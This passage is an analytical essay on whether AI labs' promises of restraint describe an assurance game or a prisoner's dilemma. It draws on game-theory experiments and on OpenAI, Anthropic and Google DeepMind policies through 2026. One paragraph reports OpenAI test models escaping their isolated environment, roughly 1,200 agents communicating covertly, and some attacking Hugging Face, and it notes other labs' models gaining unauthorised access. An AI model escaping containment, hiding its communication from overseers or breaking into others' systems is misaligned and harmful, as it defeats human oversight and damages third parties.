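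Hassabis told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," rejecting an old Facebook motto. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who did not realise they were holding dangerous material, and urged competitors to be more careful. He did not repeat the suggestion of a pause or offer to do anything in return.

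DeepMind already had to decide how careful to be with its own discoveries. On 29 March 2022, two weeks after the podcast episode, its researchers published a paper that found developers were making language models too large and training them on too little text. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was trained on over four times as much text, and it performed better for about the same computing cost. Other developers who read the paper could build more capable models for the same money.

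Hassabis said that DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether it would be wrong to publish this, since less scrupulous companies might use it. DeepMind went ahead partly because "we weren't the only people to know". If rivals already had the result, secrecy would barely have slowed them. But DeepMind could not be sure all of them had it. Any laboratory can also use the same argument to justify a step that others are about to take.

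DeepMind was slower to release products. It was considering a private test of its own chatbot, Sparrow, in 2023, once Sparrow could do things that ChatGPT could not, such as cite its sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said. DeepMind and Anthropic had both been holding back chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT, though apparently the two had not agreed to do so.

Hassabis also expected to share less research. He said DeepMind would have to start thinking about "freeloaders", including some countries, who read other people's work and contributed nothing. Secrecy would make it harder for them to copy dangerous methods, but also harder for other laboratories to tell how close DeepMind was to AGI, which they would need to know to pause at the same time.

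## Whether the statements describe an assurance game

In an assurance game, a leader would hold back if rivals did, while in a prisoner's dilemma, a leader would race even if rivals held back. None of the eight statements below, made between 2015 and 2022, makes clear which the speaker would do. An answer counts only if the speaker stated it explicitly, so statements that only hint at one are marked "not stated".

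| Statement | Prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing? | Would hold back if rivals did? | Would hold back alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's essay on regulation, March 2015 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman's email about Google, May 2015 | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Hassabis at Asilomar, January 2017 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Asilomar principle on races, January 2017 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
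| Musk to the governors, July 2017 | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Brockman's email to Musk, January 2018 | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | Yes | Not stated | Yes, for a trusted rival |
| Hassabis on DeepMind's podcast, March 2022 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

Six of the eight statements express a preference for mutual restraint, if cooperating on safety standards counts as restraint. Hassabis's two remarks and the Asilomar principle express only this preference, and Musk added only that rivals would crush a company that held back alone. People in either game could truthfully say all of this. Altman's two statements don't express the preference. In his essay he asked for rules that would speed up good developers, and in his email he doubted that anyone could stop AI.

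At Asilomar in 2017, Hassabis came closest to saying that he would slow down if the other labs did, when he suggested an agreement to spend three years on verification. That doesn't show an assurance game, because a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would also want an agreement if somebody could enforce it. Hassabis was more direct at Davos in January 2026, when he said he thought he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing. That is good evidence of what he wanted in 2026, but weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2017.

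OpenAI's two statements from 2018 are unusual because they describe holding back alone, which a player in either game would refuse to do. Taken literally, Brockman's email means that OpenAI would drop out of a close race, and the Charter means that it would yield to a rival it trusted. A company that could accept losing to one laboratory but not to another may be playing a different game with each.

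### Why a promise might tell a rival nothing

Even if a leader had said plainly in 2017, "We will hold back," rivals would have had a reason to ignore the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave that reason in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the first section's assurance game, a laboratory that intends to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races too, so it will promise restraint to get the rival to hold back. A laboratory that intends to hold back will make the same promise. The promise therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do", in Aumann's words as quoted in Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000).

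The objection depends on whether a player who doesn't cooperate gains when the other player does. In the original deer hunt, a man who chases a hare gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he has no reason to mislead his partner. A lab that races does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to mislead that rival.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) applies two tests to a message like this. The first is whether the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. In an assurance game the speaker would, because a laboratory that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. The second is whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the message only if it was true. The message fails this test for Aumann's reason, and in a prisoner's dilemma it fails both. Farrell and Rabin took the objection seriously but suspected that talk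 would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

Charness tested this in Barcelona with 252 people, almost all students. They played in pairs for small sums and changed partners every round. In some sessions, one player first sent the other a slip of paper saying which move they intended to make.

| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Rounds in which both cooperated |
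|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt without messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before move | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message after sender's move | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before move | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Talk worked far better in the stag hunt than Aumann's reasoning predicts. It worked less well when everyone knew that the sender had already chosen a move, which may be closer to the position of a chief executive who recommends restraint after ordering the computers for the next model. Charness also describes another team's stag hunt in which both players sent messages at once. Players promised to cooperate 81% of the time and cooperated 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages.

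The prisoner's dilemma sessions are discouraging for anyone trying to interpret a lab leader's statements, because players promised to cooperate almost as often as in the stag hunt and then usually broke their word. If a laboratory thinks its rival is equally likely to behave like the students in either game, a promise of restraint should raise its estimate that the rival is in a stag hunt from 50% to 55%. The laboratory should then put the chance that the rival will keep its promise at about 56%, still below the 2/3 threshold.

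### What would make a promise believable

A promise is more convincing if it comes with a sacrifice that a deceiver would not make. In the assurance game, each laboratory gets 2 if both race. A laboratory that persuades its rival to hold back gets 3 if it then races and 4 if it also holds back, so it gains 1 by deceiving and 2 by keeping its promise. If it first gives up something worth 1.5, perhaps by postponing a valuable product, deceiving would leave it worse off than mutual racing, so the rival can infer that it means to hold back. Charness cites a theoretical result by Hurkens that even a tiny sacrifice can be enough.

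This does not work in a prisoner's dilemma, where fooling the rival is worth 3 (5 instead of 2) and honest restraint is worth only 2. A deceiver would therefore make any sacrifice that an honest laboratory would.

Rivals must also know about the sacrifice. Anthropic explained its delay of Claude only after the delay had ended, and OpenAI delayed GPT-2 openly but gave up little by doing so.

Repeated dealings are another possible basis for trust. Aumann argued in his Nobel lecture that the theory of repeated games can explain trust and cooperation even among selfish players. Farrell and Rabin note that an invitation to cooperate would be believable if someone who cheated ended up sufficiently worse off than someone who had never cooperated. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that very rapid progress could make AI development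 more like a game played only once.

Laboratories would need to trust each other less if they could inspect each other's work. Askell and colleagues note that some parties to discussions about autonomous weapons have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to accept strict rules. They suggest that laboratories open up in stages, each in response to the other, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one stage. Of the eight statements, only Altman's essay proposed any monitoring, and he wanted companies to show their systems to regulators rather than to each other.

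### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Since most of the statements fit both games, it matters what the leaders thought was at stake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, imagines two countries that could rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the other does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10%, and the world that follows is a compromise between what the two countries want. Rushing is the better choice if the other country is rushing. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk and may well not be worth it.

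Whether it is worth it depends on how much you would dislike a world led by the other side. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by your side 1 and a world led by the other side u, and suppose that the compromise is worth the average of 1 and u. Racing alone is then worth 0.5 to you, and mutual restraint is worth

0.9 × (1 + u)/2

The payoff from mutual restraint is more than 0.5 if u is above 1/9. A leader who thinks a rival's victory would be half as good as his own gets 0.675 and is in an assurance game. One who thinks a rival's victory would be no better than extinction gets only 0.45 and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

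OpenAI's founders may have been close to the second position. If they thought the AGI dictatorship they feared from Hassabis would be nearly as bad as extinction, they would have wanted to race even if DeepMind had convinced them that it would go slowly. That fear is the strongest evidence in the early record for a prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't conclusive. Brockman and Sutskever expressed it while trying to persuade Musk to give up control of OpenAI, and comparing Musk to Hassabis, whom Musk feared, was a good way to persuade him.

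*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people who see the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma overestimate the prize for winning and underestimate the danger of racing. The paper, which focuses mainly on nations, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and revises its payoffs in three steps.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
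| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They assign a lower value to mutual racing because AI could cause several kinds of catastrophe, including a takeover by AI systems, misuse by people and a preventive war. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first of these dangers. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

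They doubt the prize because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. It might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. A sudden burst of AI self-improvement could create such a lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own systems.

The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but they help to locate the disagreement, which is about whether racing alone is still better than mutual restraint. Showing that a race would be dangerous does not settle this, because making mutual racing worse leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. The doubts about the prize only make racing alone and mutual restraint equally good. The last step turns the game into an assurance game by relying on the benefits of international cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this cooperation to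 work better with verification and enforcement, so their argument is more persuasive about a game that governments could create than about the one laboratories were in before 2023.

They take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that does not race makes its opponent less likely to race.

### Leaders who fit neither game

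Some leaders, like Zuckerberg in 2017, may not have wanted a general slowdown. More careful companies expect less cooperation from a company with such a leader and, as Askell and colleagues point out, fear more harm if it gets ahead.

Other leaders might slow down only if they were ahead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and Bostrom thought at Asilomar that it was the most promising option. Hassabis hoped that DeepMind would be in the vanguard, and OpenAI meant to stay at the cutting edge, so both may have imagined slowing down from first place. Hassabis made his remarks in 2017 and early 2022, when he could reasonably think that DeepMind led the field, so we can't tell from them what he would have done in second place. OpenAI's Charter is the exception, because its promise to stop competing applied only if OpenAI was behind.

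An owner could also overrule a leader who described his preferences honestly, as Alphabet could have overruled Hassabis. Governments may be even harder to persuade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 report to the US Congress in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A government that followed this advice would be unlikely to welcome a pause by its best laboratories, even if all their chief executives were in an assurance game.

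### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, were less interested in classifying the game than in changing it. They identified five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

- It is more confident that others will cooperate.
- It expects more from mutual cooperation.
- It loses less if it cooperates and others don't.
- It gains less by taking advantage of others' cooperation.
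- It expects a worse result if nobody cooperates.

The last four change the payoffs. In the first section's assurance game, a one-point change to any one payoff can lower the trust threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, no single one-point change would make restraint the better choice, and more trust would not help. A laboratory that knows it is in an assurance game can therefore improve its prospects in several ways, including by being open about its plans. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would need larger changes to the payoffs and probably somebody to enforce them.

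Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean that companies keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing in other ways, which is milder than a pause. They believed that many AI companies would prefer less risk than competition pushed them to accept, and cited the companies' safety teams and voluntary principles as evidence. These measures require fairly little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of what a company would give up near AGI.

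They also thought cooperation would be harder when the leading companies were closely matched, because a company could then expect to gain more by breaking an agreement. They gave OpenAI's promise to stop competing as one example of how to avoid a harmful race. Their other suggestions included joint research on safety and correcting mistaken beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict.

Other industries offer precedents for cooperation between laboratories. American nuclear operators have an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear institute is generally considered more successful. They suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. If so, the better precedent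 is the one in which companies did not have to rely on each other's word.

### Pacing and racing over time

In the games so far, each laboratory chooses once between two options, but real laboratories can change speed whenever they like. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this situation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote in September 2026, after Amodei had called for "pacing the frontier" and several rivals had supported him. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier AI progress so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies interested only in profit would slow down in this way voluntarily.

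In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. The more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters tend to happen, may rise as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A pause removes the danger only once the threshold has caught up with the frontier.

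A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability increases. If both firms advance together, each firm's profits therefore grow at rate α − β.

The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth the same to the firms as it is under the changing hazard. The effective hazard determines which kinds of behaviour can be equilibria. The last column of the table uses g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

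| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No | Below 0.05 |
| Between the two limits | Yes | Yes | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes | Above 0.15 |

Suppose these two firms are tied at the safety threshold and time is measured in years. If they race, their profits grow at 0.1 a year. If they pace, they develop at half speed and their profits grow at 0.05. Racing therefore adds 0.05 to their growth, so they prefer joint pacing if the effective hazard is at least 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster in a year. If safety research advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would reduce their growth by only 0.02, and they would prefer it at any hazard of at least 0.02.

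In the basic model, this preference is also enough to make joint pacing an equilibrium for firms tied at the threshold. Each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up and responds by racing too, so a firm that cheats never gets a useful lead and only starts a race that both firms like less than joint pacing.

But it does not guarantee that the firms will pace. Between 0.05 and 0.15, the firms are in an assurance game, in which each does best to pace if it expects the other to pace, and to race if it expects the other always to race. Below 0.05, both firms prefer mutual racing, so an honest leader would not say he wanted everybody to slow down. Above 0.15, a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

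The outcome also depends on where the firms start. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 everywhere above the threshold and firms discount future profits at 0.2 a year. Two tied firms that have already passed the threshold will pause if safety research can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they will keep racing and accept the risk. If one firm is ahead, then in the pacing equilibrium the other races until it draws level. A leader willing to slow down only while staying in first place would not accept this.

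AI companies can't see each other's unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example with a hazard of 0.1, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is at most about four years. With a hazard of 0.06, the limit falls to about eight months. With an effective hazard of 0.15 or more, joint pacing would be an equilibrium however long the delay.

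If the delay is too long, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both still prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing but each would do better by racing while the other paced. With the same profits and the same fear of disaster, they could be in an assurance game if they saw each other's progress quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research.

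Some of the model's assumptions may make pacing look easier than it is. For example, no firm ever wins the race outright, so the others always have time to retaliate against one that cheats. Firms in the model also ignore harm to the public, which makes pacing look harder, because firms that considered this harm would be more willing to slow down.

The version with hidden capabilities also assumes that a model creates no risk before its release. But a laboratory might lose control of a model it was still testing or using internally. Outside evaluators would then need to look for danger as well as secret progress, and rivals would need to trust the evaluators' reports.

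## After 2022: what became of the promises and safeguards

In February 2023, less than three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI was still citing its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first. *Planning for AGI and beyond* named three features of OpenAI's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome, all of which have since changed.

| Safeguard named in February 2023 | Its state in September 2026 |
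|---|---|
| The Charter's clause on assisting other projects instead of racing them | Still in the Charter on OpenAI's website, but absent from the principles of April 2026 |
| A cap on investors' returns | Gone since the restructuring of October 2025 |
| A nonprofit that could override for-profit interests | Still appoints the company's directors, but otherwise controls only safety and security decisions |

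In the same essay, OpenAI wrote that "coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. It added that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. This was a clearer preference for mutual restraint than Altman had expressed in 2015.

### Whether the Charter still applies

The clause nearly disappeared in the restructuring. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on keeping it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new public benefit corporation (PBC) must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC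 will use" to pursue its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI thereby renewed its promise to stop competing. But the coalition, which wants the clause to be as strong as possible, concedes that the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The agreement requires OpenAI to give California 21 days' notice before changing its mission, but not before editing the Charter. An attorney general would probably find it easier to sue OpenAI for taking the Charter down than for failing to assist a rival.

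Another part of the agreement might do more to support the clause. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue, the directors would have to disregard what it cost investors. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not explained publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

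Most of the directors who would make that decision have duties to both the nonprofit and the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year by a two-thirds vote.

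On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published five new principles under Altman's name. They left out its Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the new principles guided its work. But the Charter was still on its website in September with the promise intact, so Desmarais went too far in concluding, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

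In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain why the clause was missing. He gave only general reasons for changing principles, saying that OpenAI had to update its positions as it learned more and that it was now a much larger force in the world.

The closest replacement is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI and its rivals would apparently work on the problems together before OpenAI went further, whereas under the Charter OpenAI would stop and its rival would carry on. That is closer to the mutual restraint of an assurance game, but Altman did not commit OpenAI to it. He named no trigger and did not say what would happen if the other laboratories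 refused.

### Had a rival met the conditions?

By 2026, one could reasonably argue that Anthropic had met at least one of the clause's conditions. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he was right, a competitor a year behind OpenAI would have been well inside the two-year window the Charter suggested as a trigger. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with new models that significantly advanced the state of the art.

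An accident at OpenAI strengthened the argument. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, the AI company that had copied OpenAI's practice of staged release in 2019. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Anyone who thinks the clause exists to let the most careful laboratory finish first could see the accident as a reason for OpenAI to step aside.

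OpenAI could have answered each point. The clause applies only if the rival comes close to AGI "before we do", and Altman's forecast was about OpenAI's own system. He might also call a system AGI that falls short of the Charter's definition. On safety, Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its own pledge to pause.

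OpenAI could also have doubted that Anthropic was "value-aligned". Altman wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". Musk had used the same image against DeepMind in 2015. Someone who thinks nobody should have that power will find it hard to help a single rival get it first, however careful that rival is. This would be a coherent reason to abandon the clause, but Altman did not give it as his reason.

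The timing therefore supports invoking the clause, but the case that Anthropic was ahead is weak. In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regarded the obligation, and asked it to say in its first annual report whether it was still committed and how it would keep the promise.

### OpenAI's safeguards when a rival has none

The clause concerned a careful rival, and in April 2025 OpenAI made a rule for a rival that wasn't careful. The rule was part of a revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's procedure for deciding what safeguards its models need. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new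 ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its safeguards if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the change only if it:

- judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase
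- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this provision as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) covered criticism of the provision and reported reactions from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

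OpenAI justifies relaxing its safeguards on the basis of risk, not lost customers. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little harm. This argument is persuasive for misuse, but much less so for a model that acts dangerously on its own. If two uncontrolled models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the second raises the total risk from 5% to almost 10%. The requirement not to increase overall risk should therefore stop OpenAI from relaxing safeguards against its own models acting dangerously, whatever its rivals do.

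Even with these conditions, the least careful developer could lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a reckless company releases a model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than that company. If other companies followed the same rule, they could all end up at 4.

The provision partly fits an assurance game, since a player in that game would also lower its safeguards when a rival did. But such a player would be willing to hold back further if its rivals did too, and the provision does not commit OpenAI to that. Judging by the text, OpenAI reserved a right to lower a commitment, with better protection against abuse than critics suggested.

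Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the *Preparedness Framework* in September 2026 and did not accuse it of using this provision. The coalition complained instead that OpenAI had made weaker promises in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. That document leaves out the commitment to stop further development once a model reaches Critical capability, and it largely ignores models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the new framework, so the narrower promises are the more enforceable ones. When OpenAI published the document, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law.

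The company then showed some restraint that did not depend on rivals. It paused some training and testing after the Hugging Face attack, when its forthcoming model Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had also begun to rewrite the framework and had added monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

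This pause was a visible sacrifice, which can make a promise of restraint believable. But it was short, and OpenAI was responding to an embarrassing accident. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain objects that it was improvising Astra's safeguards instead. A laboratory that slows down because its own models have frightened it may do so again, but its rivals could not count on that.

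The safety committee is better evidence that somebody at OpenAI can say no. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no resistance from the company. But these were delays to releases, and the committee's part-time members had no known staff of their own to help them look into how OpenAI was training the next model.

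### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by promising to hold back regardless of what others did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

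On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. In its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It argued that the developers who had paused would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

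Anthropic had changed its answer to the first section's question, "Would you hold back alone?", from yes to no. Kaplan's remark leaves open whether Anthropic would pause if its competitors did, so its reasons fit an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

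Competition cannot fully explain the change, because Anthropic already had well-funded competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. But it now faced the prospect of having to keep the pledge sooner. Suppose a pause would cost a company $100 million, and the chance of needing one is 5%. The pledge then has an expected cost of $5 million. If better models raise that chance to 60%, the expected cost rises to $60 million. A company can make such a promise sincerely and drop it when it becomes expensive. Brockman and Sutskever had similarly feared that Musk's intentions would change once OpenAI was making real progress.

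Anthropic's argument is also weaker for a company in the lead than for one that is level with its competitors or behind them. As Bostrom pointed out at Asilomar, a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety without letting a careless rival set the pace.

The change had some merit. Semafor describes the old pledge as a binary trigger, and reports that a board member preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A pledge is of little use if the company expects to break it. Anthropic (2026) said it also wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the new policy provides for published risk reports with external review. These reports could help a rival judge how careful Anthropic was.

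But without the pledge, the same rival should be less confident that Anthropic will hold back. If the rival's estimate of that chance fell from 70% to 60%, below the 2/3 threshold in the first section's example, it would start racing.

Unlike OpenAI's rule, Anthropic's new policy opens with safety recommendations for the whole industry, and it has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic therefore replaced its earlier promise, which did not take rivals into account, with a policy that explicitly does. But frequent revisions also made it easier to doubt how long any particular wording would last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between 2 April and 8 July, whereas the first version had lasted 13 months. Some of those revisions may be minor, but a rival deciding whether to hold back for a year needs a promise that will last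 that long.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google reacted to a rival much sooner. In January 2023, the same month TIME published Hassabis's appeal for caution, The New York Times described an internal presentation on how Google would release AI faster. Pichai had tried to speed up product reviews. Through a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", Google pushed its fairness and ethics reviewers to approve AI products more quickly. It also planned to find ways for development teams to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

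Altman mocked Google's change on Twitter, writing that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking" as its models became more powerful. Two years later, OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards if a rival behaved badly enough. This position is more conditional than Altman's promise but does not contradict it outright, because OpenAI said it would relax them only if overall risk did not meaningfully rise.

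Google held back its chatbots while its rivals did the same, then hurried to release one after ChatGPT came out. This fits an assurance game, in which each player prefers to hold back as long as the others do, better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which Google would have released first. But Google may have waited only because it saw little money in chatbots and some risk to its reputation, until ChatGPT threatened its search business. Google also held back only products, and had not been developing the underlying models slowly.

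In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Pichai wrote that the combined group would "significantly accelerate" progress, according to *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. Two years earlier DeepMind's leaders had been trying to gain independence from Google. Now Hassabis ran a larger part of the company. A decision by him to pause near AGI would have had more effect, because Google no longer had a separate AI team to turn to. But he may also have been less likely to pause, because he was now responsible for the models Google meant to use to catch OpenAI.

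Outsiders have little evidence for judging DeepMind's safety oversight since then. In his TIME interview, Hassabis would not confirm that the ethics board from the 2014 sale existed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it survived the merger. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares how the three laboratories state their missions. Anthropic's commitment to benefit humanity comes from its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI's from the Charter it promised two attorneys general it would publish, and Google DeepMind's from the "About" page of its website.

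On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Pichai told staff that the new role would let Hassabis put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". In a memo quoted by 9to5Google (2026), Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Euronext reports that he said he was changing roles because AGI was close.

Journalists offered other explanations. Axios pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next large model, was months behind schedule and that several leading researchers had left for competitors. Nolan (2026) gave a similar explanation in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day. These accounts are compatible with the memos, since Hassabis may have wanted to think about AGI and Pichai may have wanted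 someone else to get the models out on time.

In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought Hassabis's change of role meant little because Koray Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If so, Hassabis's influence over a pause had been shrinking before his title changed. He may still persuade Pichai as Alphabet's chief scientist, and a chairman with no product deadlines may find it easier to argue for delay. But in 2022 he had imagined pausing when AGI was near, and he was handing the daily running of the laboratory to someone else when he told his staff that it was near.

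## After 2022: calls for regulation compared with positions on actual laws

If a law bound every lab, voluntary promises would matter less, because a company could hold back without having to trust its rivals to do the same. Altman asked the US Senate for such a law on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### Altman's licensing agency

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Altman's answer when a senator asked the witnesses which reforms they would make if they ruled for a day. He wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI projects above a certain level of capability. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

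Altman said the easiest way to decide who needed a licence was to measure the computing power used in training, though the limit would have to change as methods improved. He preferred to base the decision on defined dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted licences "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", not for the models of 2023. His 2015 essay had similarly proposed rules for superhuman AI.

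Altman's opening statement mentioned licences for both "development and release", so the agency might have been able to stop a laboratory from training a model as well as from releasing it, which would have been a real limit on racing. But OpenAI would have given up nothing at the time, because by Altman's account its existing products did not need a licence.

IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with him. She wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, not the technology itself, and to build on existing regulators. Gary Marcus supported an agency and wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator. The rules might then do little except "keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, thought that companies would "run circles around" any agency that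 lacked money and scientific expertise.

### OpenAI and the European AI Act

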